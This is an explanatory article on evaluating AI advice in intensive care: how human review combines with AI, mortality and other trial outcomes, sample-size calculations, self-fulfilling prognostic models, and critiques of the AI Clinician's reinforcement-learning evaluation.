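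Doctors who saw the AI's input before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's input first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1 to 16). Among those who answered first, the AI's input raised this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

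Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, similarly found across 52 clinical studies that clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. People who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them reject good advice. This may partly explain why the interns in Guangzhou, who also answered first, did worse than DeepSeek alone.

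However, Everett and colleagues' answer-first group did not get an independent second opinion. The doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and those answers influenced the AI even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the input, and 3% of the time when they weren't. A doctor with the wrong diagnosis could easily mistake the AI's repetition of it for confirmation.

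Hospitals can avoid the problem by running the AI on the patient's record while the doctor writes a plan, and exchanging the two answers only when both are finished. That would suit slower decisions, such as which antibiotic to use or whether to take a patient off a ventilator. When blood pressure is falling fast, hospitals should show doctors useful advice without waiting for them to finish a written plan.

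### A second opinion or a formality

The best argument for keeping both opinions is that people and AI make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, published by analytica-world, describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results. Disagreement between the clinician and the AI is therefore a useful warning. In the invented example, exactly one of the two is right in 150 of the 1,000 decisions, and those are worth a senior doctor's time.

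But to do better than someone who always sides with the AI, the senior doctor would have to choose correctly in more than two-thirds of those 150 disagreements, because the AI is right in 100 of them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 78% of such disagreements, so the senior would have to do better than that, on questions that a colleague or the AI had got wrong.

As AI improves, it gets harder for a clinician's review to increase the number of correct decisions. Suppose a newer AI is right in 980 of the 1,000 decisions, with 140 useful corrections and only 10 harmful ones. The selective clinician, who accepts 80% of useful corrections and 10% of harmful ones, would now make 850 + 112 − 1 = 961 correct decisions. That is 19 fewer than the newer AI would make alone, although the same review added 25 correct decisions with the weaker AI.

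In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having people correct its errors is likely to make care worse. One reason they give is that people tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Two of the co-authors have financial interests in AI companies. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

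The pooled experiments fit their argument fairly well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. The pair beat both when the person was stronger, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

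People may be able to learn that skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and attributes the poor average result to experiments that gave people too little chance to learn. The skill is hard to learn in an ICU, because a patient who recovers after a doctor overrules the AI might have recovered anyway.

Doctors in ordinary practice may not yet be accepting AI advice without checking it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as strong evidence against copying, but the notes would also be similar if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot.

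John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Hospitals may also have a legal duty to keep a doctor involved, whether or not that improves accuracy.

The stronger reason in intensive care is that some errors are more severe than others, but the formula weights them all equally. If the 961 correct decisions include catching a lethal dose, they may be worth more than 980 that don't. The London doctors were also best at catching extreme doses. For now, it seems sensible for ICU doctors to keep the power to stop any suggestion, but a hospital shouldn't count on their review to catch a plausible mistake during a night shift.

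## Which outcome should be counted, and how many patients would a trial need?

The best main outcome for a trial of AI advice in intensive care is death from any cause within 90 days, wherever the patient dies. It matters to everyone, and nobody can lower the death rate by moving patients or rewording their records. But AI advice may change that rate only slightly, and a trial might need tens or even hundreds of thousands of patients to detect such a small change. Trials that measure other outcomes need fewer patients, but several of those outcomes can improve while patients do no better.

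### Where and when a death counts

ICU mortality counts deaths in the unit, and in-hospital mortality counts deaths before the patient leaves hospital. Hospitals can easily get both from their own records, but both depend on how soon patients leave. Suppose an AI flags patients who seem well enough to leave, and staff discharge them earlier. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 patients, and the advice saves no one but changes where some patients die.

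| | Usual care | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the ICU | 140 | 120 |
| Deaths later in the hospital stay | 40 | 30 |
| Deaths after discharge, up to day 90 | 20 | 50 |
| All deaths by day 90 | 200 | 200 |

ICU mortality falls from 14% to 12% and in-hospital mortality from 18% to 15%. Counting only in-hospital deaths would suggest that the AI had saved 30 lives.

Enough patients die soon after discharge that leaving out their deaths can affect results. In Norway, 11.1% of deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack happened outside hospital, as did 16.5% of those after a stroke, according to *Comparing hospital mortality*. Counting only deaths in hospital substantially changed the national ranking of about one hospital in six.

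A fixed period such as 28 or 90 days avoids the problem if researchers trace patients after they leave, which some trials don't do. *Sample size implications of mortality definitions in sepsis* describes three definitions of "90-day mortality". The first counts deaths anywhere, the second counts only deaths in hospital, and the third counts deaths in any healthcare facility that provides more intensive care than the place the patient came from. The death of a patient at home on day 50 would count only under the first definition.

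The length of follow-up can also change the result. Two examples come from Critical Care Reviews' *Critical Care Trials Reporting a Mortality Effect*, a collection of 187 randomised trials. In TICH-2, 9% of patients with bleeding in the brain had died a week after receiving tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, compared with 11% on placebo. By day 90 the figures were 22% and 21%, so the drug had at most delayed some deaths. In the SHOCK trial, doctors urgently reopened or bypassed blocked heart arteries in patients whose hearts were failing. The reduction in deaths was not statistically significant at 30 days (46.7% had died, against 56.0% in the comparison group) but was at six months (50.3% against 63.1%).

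Counting deaths within 90 days is a reasonable compromise for trials of AI advice. Ninety days is long enough to include most deaths that the ICU stay caused or postponed. With much longer follow-up, deaths from existing cancers and new illnesses add random variation unrelated to the advice.

### Deaths after doctors stop life support

Most people who die in an ICU die after someone has decided to limit their treatment. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covers 12,850 patients in 36 countries who died or had their treatment limited. For 80.9% of them, doctors withheld or withdrew life support or, very rarely, hastened death. One in five of that group survived their hospital stay, so roughly three-quarters of the deaths followed such a decision. Practice varied widely by region, and doctors withdrew treatment from 53% of the study's patients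 in Northern Europe but 6% in Latin America.

The date of death therefore depends partly on when doctors talk with the family, and AI advice could affect that timing. Suppose the invented patient with septic shock is still on a ventilator after two weeks and will not recover. If an AI's poor prognosis leads her doctors to withdraw life support on day 20, she counts as a death at 28 days. If they wait until day 35, she counts as a survivor at 28 days, though she has gained only 15 more days on a ventilator. At 90 days she counts as a death either way.

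The harder case is a patient who might have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues studied 1,431 people in Pittsburgh who died in hospital after doctors had restarted their hearts. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected severe brain damage. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, some perhaps after less than full treatment. Three or four international experts reviewed each case, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

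In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher, which is a low threshold. At least one expert put it at 10% or higher in 14% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 of 1,431 cases. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but a few may have lost a real chance. Nobody can check, because the treatment stopped. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

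Some evidence suggests that careful forecasts are reliable. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them were living with no more than moderate disability. A single bad sign did not rule out recovery. Five of the 29 tested patients who later did well had lacked normal eye reflexes in the first week. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days did well. Because so few patients recovered, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

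### Predictions that bring about the death they forecast

A pessimistic prediction can come true because doctors act on it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records estimates a 9% chance for a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO, and she dies. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, which contain only deaths among such patients, the estimate drops to 0%. The hospital never finds out whether ECMO has improved in the meantime.

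The usual accuracy checks would miss this. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still separate survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.

For example, suppose an ICU has two groups of patients of equal size and gives everyone the same demanding treatment. In the first group 60% survive, and in the second 40%. A model correctly ranks the second group as higher risk, so the hospital stops giving that group the treatment, and its survival drops to 25%. The chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, counting ties as half, then rises from 60% to 68%. The model appears more accurate because 15 more patients in every 100 in the second group die.

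The proof covers a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but the harm doesn't depend on extreme treatment effects. The same paper also shows that if a model's predicted death rates match the actual rates both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatment.

A correct prediction can also look wrong because doctors acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluid and steroids and prevent the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. A model may therefore appear less accurate as it saves more lives, so researchers can't use its accuracy after installation to judge whether it helps patients.

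Developers are already building AI for decisions about life support, including the system that Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight during training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would help only if the record shows which decisions the predictions influenced. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* raises the fair objection that some of these "self-fulfilling" predictions may simply reflect doctors correctly recognising that a patient is dying.

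A randomised trial can distinguish the two. Researchers would generate a prediction for every patient but show it to doctors for only one group, then compare patients with equally poor predictions across the groups. If more of these patients die when their doctors have seen the prediction, it is contributing to deaths. If the same number die, but sooner and after less time on machines, many families would consider that an improvement.

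### What other outcomes can and can't show

Researchers often use outcomes other than death because they change more than death rates do, or because patients care about more than survival. The main candidates are listed below, where "adjudicated" errors are those that independent reviewers identify from the record.

| Outcome | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and out of hospital | Faster recovery and fewer readmissions, as well as deaths | How the patient is doing at home; earlier discharge counts as a gain even if it does no good |
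| Organ-support-free days | Less time on a ventilator, vasopressors or dialysis, as well as deaths | Opposite effects on survival and recovery, which can cancel out |
| Function and quality of life | Whether survivors can think, walk and live independently | Patients whom researchers can't reach months later |
| Adjudicated errors | Whether the advice prevented the mistakes it was meant to prevent | Whether those mistakes made any difference to the patient |

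The day counts combine death and recovery in a single number, usually by assigning patients who die a zero or the worst possible score. Their average can therefore hide a large difference in deaths. If ten patients all survive and each has 14 days free of organ support in the first 28, the group averages 14 days. Another group of ten has the same average if five die and score zero while five recover at once and score 28.

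Trials also define these counts inconsistently. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (2025) found that just over half of studies didn't say how many days they gave a patient who died during follow-up. A patient who goes home on day 30 and dies on day 60 might score 30 days in one trial and none in another. The number of patients needed is also hard to calculate because the scores tend to pile up at the extremes, as *Sample size estimation in clinical trials using ventilator-free days* explains for a similar count.

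Organ-support-free days worked well in REMAP-CAP, a trial in critically ill patients with COVID-19. The median was 10 days with the drug tocilizumab and 0 without it, and deaths also fell, from 36% to 28%. But unlike a drug, AI might recommend taking a patient off a ventilator. If doctors follow that advice, the count improves immediately, even if the patient wasn't ready. A trial of ventilator advice should therefore also count how many patients have to go back on the ventilator.

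Measuring function matters most when a treatment saves people who are badly injured. In DESTINY II, surgeons removed part of the skull in older patients with severe strokes to make room for swelling. The surgery cut deaths within six months from 73% to 33%, but most survivors depended on others and none was free of significant disability. In CLEAR III, a clot-dissolving drug in the brain cut deaths from 29% to 18%, but the share of patients left with the most severe disability rose from 9% to 17%. If the trials had counted only deaths, both treatments would have looked like simple successes. Gaudry, Messika and Ricard found in *Patient-important outcomes in randomized controlled trials in critically ill patients* that only 10% of trials published in 2013 measured anything, apart from survival, that matters to patients after they leave the ICU.

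Errors are the most practical outcome for a small trial because they are common. If 40% of patients experience a serious error and AI advice cuts that to 30%, a trial needs only about 350 patients per group to detect the difference. This is presumably why POC-AI-ICU, the planned trial of ChatGPT-5, uses errors as its main outcome. But reviewers don't always agree. In 48% of the cases in Elmer and colleagues' study, experts who had seen the same case disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was above or below 1%. Reviewers may disagree just as much about whether a delayed antibiotic was a mistake.

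A sensible trial would use 90-day mortality as its main outcome if it had enough patients, and adjudicated errors if it didn't. Either way, it should measure survivors' function at about six months.

### From death rates to numbers of patients

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it meets two standards. With a 5% significance level, a treatment that does nothing will produce a "significant" difference in only one trial in 20. With 80% power, a treatment that works as well as they assume will produce one in four trials out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients in each is then approximately:

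Patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the advice and p₂ the rate with it, both as fractions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.842 to 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much chance affects the death counts. For a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15%, the result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 patients per group.

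| Deaths fall from 20% to | Lives saved per 1,000 patients | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 66 | 500 |
| 15% | 50 | 900 |
| 18% | 20 | 6,000 |
| 19% | 10 | 24,600 |

Halving the difference between the death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because that difference is squared in the sample-size formula. Doctors would happily adopt cheap software that saved ten lives per 1,000 patients, but a trial would need nearly 50,000 patients to show that it did.

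With about 1,000 patients, POC-AI-ICU could reliably detect only the fall in the top row, which means preventing a third of all deaths, and few drugs do that. Dexamethasone, a steroid, became a standard treatment for severe COVID-19 after the RECOVERY trial showed that it cut deaths among hospital patients from 25.7% to 22.9%, and the trial needed 6,425 patients to show this. It would be surprising if a list of suggestions at admission reduced deaths by more than twice as much.

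### How much could advice reduce deaths?

Tracing the steps from an AI suggestion to a patient's survival gives a rough idea of what to expect. The figures below are invented, but none seems especially pessimistic.

| Step | Assumption | Of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die without the advice | 20% | 200 |
| Deaths that follow a correctable error | 10% of deaths | 20 |
| Errors that the AI catches | 70% | 14 |
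| Warnings that clinicians accept | 60% | 8.4 |
| Patients whom the correction saves | Half | 4.2 |

If AI suggestions reduced ICU mortality from 20% to 19.58%, a difference of 0.42 percentage points, they would prevent one death for every 238 patients, or 420 deaths a year in a health system with 100,000 annual ICU admissions. But a trial would need about 141,000 patients in each group to detect that difference.

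If the AI caught 95% of the errors and clinicians accepted 90% of its warnings, the gain would only double, to about 0.86 points, and the trial would still need about 34,000 patients per group. Even if every link were perfect, the AI could save only the 20 patients whose deaths followed a correctable error. Mortality would fall to 18%, and the trial would need 6,000 patients per group. The most important number may therefore be the share of ICU deaths that better decisions could prevent. If that share is 30% rather than 10%, the original gain triples to 1.26 points, and the trial would need about 15,500 patients per group.

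The chain also leaves out harm. If bad suggestions caused one additional death per 1,000 patients, the net gain would drop from 4.2 lives to 3.2, and the number of patients needed would rise to about 244,000 per group. Advice might also improve care that contained no clear error, for example by fine-tuning fluid and drug doses over several days. The chain doesn't count those gains, and nobody knows how large they are.

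Trials of this size can't rely on the usual methods. Critical Care Reviews' *UK critical care trials portfolio* lists an award of £1.039 million for a research programme built around a trial with 409 patients. To study hundreds of thousands of patients, researchers would have to randomise them through hospital record systems and use national registers to find out who died. This is easier with software than with a drug, because showing the advice to one more patient's doctors costs very little.

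### When researchers randomise whole units

The formula assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others'. Researchers often prefer to randomise whole ICUs to limit contamination, but patients in the same ICU share staff, equipment and habits, so their outcomes are more alike than those of patients in different ICUs. Each additional patient from the same unit then provides less new information. To compensate, researchers multiply the number of patients by an inflation factor:

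Inflation factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per unit. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike patients in the same unit are, from 0 (no more than patients in different units) to 1 (identical). Even a small ICC greatly increases the number of patients needed when units are big. With 500 patients per ICU and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. To detect a fall from 20% to 18%, each group then needs about 36,000 patients from 72 ICUs, instead of 6,000 patients.

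Running the trial for longer doesn't solve this, because with an ICC of 0.01, one ICU can never provide more information than 100 independent patients would (1 ÷ 0.01), however many it treats. The trial would need at least 60 ICUs per group to detect the fall to 18%, and about 1,400 per group to detect the 0.42-point gain from the chain.

Smaller clusters require far fewer extra patients. If researchers randomised doctors with 20 patients each and the ICC were the same, the factor would be only 1.19. This approach suited the Kenyan clinics, where one clinical officer saw each patient, but an ICU patient has several doctors in a single day. Another option is for each ICU to spend one period with the intervention and another without it, so that researchers can compare the unit with itself. SuDDICU did this with preventive antibiotics in 26 ICUs. This design works less well for AI advice, because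 staff may remember what they learned from the advice during the period without it.

### What earlier ICU trials found

Past ICU trials give good reason not to expect large effects. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) examined 38 trials with mortality as the main outcome, published in five leading journals over about ten years. On average, the trial researchers had planned for mortality to fall by 10.1 percentage points, but it fell by 1.4. Only seven trials found a significant benefit, and three found significant harm. In 17 of the 38, more patients died with the tested treatment than without it.

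Aberegg and colleagues suspect that many researchers work backwards, estimating how many patients they can enrol, then calculating how large an effect that number could detect and calling it their expectation. Only five of the 38 trials gave any justification for the effect they assumed. Many of the "negative" trials therefore don't show whether the treatment works. In 31 of the 38, the result was still compatible with a fall of 3 points, which would be a very worthwhile benefit.

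Sometimes the assumption comes from an earlier trial that overestimated the benefit. The *ICONIC study* planned to enrol 1,512 patients to test whether giving less oxygen would cut deaths from 24% to 18%, partly because a previous trial had found a difference of 8 percentage points. UK-ROX later tested a similar approach in 16,500 patients. Mortality was 35.4% with less oxygen and 34.9% with usual care, and the confidence interval ruled out a benefit of more than 0.7 percentage points.

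This has happened repeatedly. Critical Care Reviews lists 22 treatments whose apparent survival benefit a later, larger trial failed to confirm. The most famous is a six-hour treatment protocol for sepsis called early goal-directed therapy. In 2001, a trial with 263 patients found that it cut deaths from 46.5% to 30.5%. Three trials with 4,200 patients between them then found no benefit. By then, ordinary sepsis care had adopted earlier fluids and antibiotics, so the protocol had less to add. AI advice could go the same way if doctors in the comparison group already consult a language model on their own. (The list is an educational selection, so it can't show what share of all positive results turn out to be wrong.)

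Recent trials have become more realistic about how far a treatment can reduce deaths, but they are still too optimistic. Ridgeon, Bellomo and colleagues (2017), in *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, asked 166 clinicians about ten large trials still running. Researchers had typically assumed that deaths would fall by 5 percentage points, while the clinicians thought about 4.5 points was the most that was plausible. For a trial of ticagrelor in severe pneumonia, the researchers had assumed a fall of 11 points and planned for 568 patients. The clinicians thought the drug could achieve 3 points at most, which would take about 7,500 patients to detect.

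The survey also shows why a significant result in a small trial isn't very convincing. The clinicians typically gave each treatment a 15% chance of working as well as its researchers had assumed. At that rate, about 12 in every 100 such trials would correctly find an effect and about 4 would find one by chance, so roughly a quarter of the significant results would be false. For AI advice, the chance of preventing a third of all deaths is probably lower than 15%. If that chance is 5%, more than half of significant results from 1,000-patient trials would be false.

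### Bayesian analysis

Bayesian analysis can make a small trial more informative. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely different effects seemed before the trial, and updates it with the trial's data. The result is a probability, such as "an 80% chance that the advice reduces deaths", which is more useful to a hospital than "not significant".

Suppose that in a trial of 1,000 patients, 100 of 500 die without AI advice and 90 of 500 die with it. A conventional analysis would call the difference non-significant. In a Bayesian analysis, the answer depends on the prior:

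- With no prior opinion, there is a 79% chance that the advice reduces deaths.
- A sceptic, who expected no effect and was 95% sure that any effect was smaller than 2 points, would now put the chance at 62%.
- An enthusiast, who expected a 2-point fall and was equally sure of being within 2 points of the truth, would put it at 98%.

The data are the same in all three cases, and there are too few of them to settle the argument. This problem arose in 2026 in a real trial, TIGRIS, which tested a device that filters bacterial toxins from the blood of patients with septic shock. TIGRIS had only 157 patients, and its prior was based on a selected subgroup of an earlier trial that had found no benefit overall. With that prior, the chance of benefit was 95.3%, just above the trial's 95% threshold for success. From the TIGRIS data alone, it was 79.7%.

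Bayesian methods are most helpful when researchers agree on a sceptical prior in advance and keep adding patients until the answer is clear. REMAP-CAP worked similarly, with repeated analyses and several treatments in one continuing trial. A continuing trial would also suit AI advice because a new version of the model could enter as a new treatment.

### Choosing the patients who could benefit

Another way to reduce the number of patients needed is enrichment, which means enrolling only patients who are likely to benefit. Goligher, Zampieri and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for the future of ICU trials*, point out that ICU patients have such different illnesses and histories that the average effect of a treatment gets diluted. A simple form of enrichment is to enroll sicker patients. If the trial enrolled only patients with septic shock and 40% of them died without the advice, the same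 chain would save 8.4 lives per 1,000 patients instead of 4.2, and the trial would need about 53,000 patients per group instead of 141,000.

Randomising only patients in whom the AI detects an apparent serious error would shrink the trial much further. Suppose the AI runs in silent mode on 1,000 patients and finds what looks like a serious uncorrected error in 100 of them, 30 of whom would die without a warning. The software then shows the warning to the doctors of a randomly chosen half. If the chain's other figures hold, warnings for all 100 would save 4.2 lives, reducing mortality in this group from 30% to 25.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,800 patients per group. The AI would have to monitor about 36,000 patients to find these 3,600, compared with 282,000 in the original trial. The other 900 in every 1,000 get no warning, so including their deaths would only make the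 effect harder to detect.

Enrichment can fail if researchers choose the wrong patients. In a 2014 trial of vitamin D, only patients with a severe deficiency seemed to benefit. Among them, 29% died with vitamin D and 46% died without it. A larger trial then enrolled only patients with a deficiency. Slightly more of them died with vitamin D than without it, and those with the worst deficiency did no better with it.

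Randomising warnings also means hiding some of them from doctors. The kidney alert trial did this, and because deaths rose at two hospitals, the patients there whose alerts stayed hidden may have been better off. Hiding a warning is defensible when experts disagree about whether acting on it would help, as with a suggestion to add vasopressin sooner. Hiding a warning about a tenfold overdose or a drug the patient is allergic to would be indefensible, so the trial would have to show those warnings to everyone and couldn't measure how many lives they save.

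## Can past patient records show whether following the AI would save lives?

Past records can suggest that following an AI's advice would save lives, but they can't establish it. Instead of running an enormous trial, researchers can run the AI on old cases and check whether patients were less likely to die when their doctors happened to do what it would have advised. Several studies have found that they were. These concordance comparisons can mislead because doctors and an AI may agree most often about patients who are easy to treat.

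### Why patients whose treatment matched do better

Suppose an ICU treats 1,000 patients and the AI's advice makes no difference to any of them. Among the 800 easy cases, 5% die, and treatment matches the advice 90% of the time. Among the 200 hard cases, 40% die, and treatment matches the advice only 40% of the time.

| | Deaths when treatment matched the advice | Deaths when it differed |
|---|---|---|
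| Easy cases | 36 of 720 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Hard cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| All patients | 68 of 800 (8.5%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

Patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice died a third as often as the other patients, although the advice had no effect. Nine in ten of the patients whose treatment matched were easy cases, compared with four in ten of the others.

If the record shows which cases were hard, researchers can compare easy cases with easy ones and hard cases with hard ones, and the difference in death rates disappears. But the record misses some signs of severity, such as mottled skin. Suppose 100 of the 200 hard cases look easy in the record. After researchers adjust for the recorded severity, the death rate is about 10% when treatment matched the AI's advice and 22% when it didn't, so the useless advice still appears to halve deaths.

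A recent example is VentPilot, an AI that recommends ventilator settings. Among 283 patients in Seoul, those whose care more closely matched its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days. Among 1,011 patients at Mayo Clinic, the difference was 3.1 days. The researchers weighted the comparison to make the groups more alike. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

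### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment recommender mentioned earlier. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 ICU stays at a Boston hospital, using reinforcement learning:

1. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate.
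2. A program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, known as states.
3. They reduced treatment to 25 options, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each option, and ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They assigned 100 points to a patient who survived 90 days and −100 to one who died. The program then searched for the option in each state that would lead to the most points in the long run.

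The AI Clinician would identify the state of the hypothetical patient with septic shock and look up the best treatment for that state. If patients in that state had tended to recover after a moderate vasopressor dose and little fluid, it would recommend the same for her.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 stays in 128 other American ICUs. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Patients whose doses were close to its advice had the lowest death rate. The AI's estimated score was 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors.

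The AI's score of 84.5 is implausibly high. If everyone survived, the score would be 100, apart from a small discount for later outcomes. Ignoring that discount, a score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, and including it would make the rate even lower. But 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital, so better doses of two familiar kinds of drug would have had to prevent at least half of all deaths. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, which describes VentAI, a later system for ventilator settings, reports a similar lead, with an estimated score of 83.3 against 51.1 for doctors.

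### How a few patients come to carry the estimate

Nobody had treated patients according to the AI Clinician's advice, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate its score from patients whom doctors had treated without it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing a treatment in each situation. The usual method, importance weighting, keeps the patients whose doctors did what the AI would have done and counts each of them several times to represent similar patients who received something else.

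Suppose doctors make two treatment decisions for each of 1,000 similar patients with septic shock. At noon, the AI recommends a vasopressor for all of them, but doctors give it to only 200, or 20%. Each of those 200 therefore counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 patients. By 4 p.m., 150 of the 200 are better and 50 are worse, and the AI advises each group differently.

| Condition at 4 p.m. | Patients | Doctors do what the AI advises again | Weight of each | Patients they stand in for |
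|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 150 | 75 (50%) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 750 |
| Worse | 50 | 5 (10%) | 5 × 10 = 50 | 250 |

Only 80 of the 1,000 patients still count toward the estimate. Five of them have a weight of 50 each, so they make up a quarter of it, and the other 75 have a weight of 10 each. If 6 of the 75 and 2 of the five die, the estimated death rate under the AI's policy is (6 × 10 + 2 × 50) ÷ 1,000 = 16%. If one more of the five had died, it would be 21%. If 20% of the original 1,000 died under their doctors' care, that one death would change the AI's apparent effect from 40 lives saved per 1,000 patients to 10 extra deaths.

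Real stays involve many more decisions. If doctors and the AI agreed half the time at each of 13 decisions, only about one patient in 8,000 would match throughout. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, where they tested a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician's. Of the 3,855 patients in their test, an average of only 25 had any weight. Those patients also had unusually short ICU stays of about 4 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the average patient.

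To avoid excluding so many patients from the evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers assumed that the AI would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 options 1% of the time. A patient who received a different treatment from the AI's preferred one then still counted, but with very little weight. If the AI was equally likely to choose any of the other 24 options, and doctors were as likely to give the AI's preferred treatment as the one the patient received, one mismatch makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

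### What the critics found

One way to test an evaluation method is to try it on a policy that nobody would want. Gottesman and colleagues did this with a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, and under one standard method it scored higher than every alternative, including the doctors' care. The weighting had excluded everyone who received either treatment, so the score came only from the healthiest patients.

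They also plotted death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to support the policy. But the curves looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so a large gap is often just a sign of a very sick patient. The AI Clinician paper had relied partly on a plot of this kind. (Three of the AI Clinician's authors, including Komorowski, also worked on the Gottesman paper, so they knew about these problems.)

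Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the AI Clinician's published results had the same flaw. Its developers had built 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was the familiar effect of dropping treated patients. They argued that the AI could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

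The explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it doesn't make the AI's score reliable. If the method can rate giving no treatment above ordinary care because of which patients it drops, it can overrate other policies for the same reason, and the error will be harder to spot when the policy looks sensible.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using 5,366 patients. In the case they showed, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model and a single hand-picked patient. However, Gottesman and colleagues had found that their own policy recommended minimal treatment for very sick patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the program rated minimal treatment more highly.

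The AI Clinician had some protection against this because it could choose only treatments that doctors had used fairly often. Even so, according to figures in the 2019 reply, doctors had chosen the recommended option no more than 5% of the time in 237 of the 750 states, so there is little evidence about those recommendations.

The four-hour blocks can also hide why a patient was treated. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the average pressure may look normal. The program could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise. A simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, later found that models trained on fixed time blocks adapt poorly when decisions come at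 irregular times. The usual tests can't detect this weakness if they use records divided in the same way.

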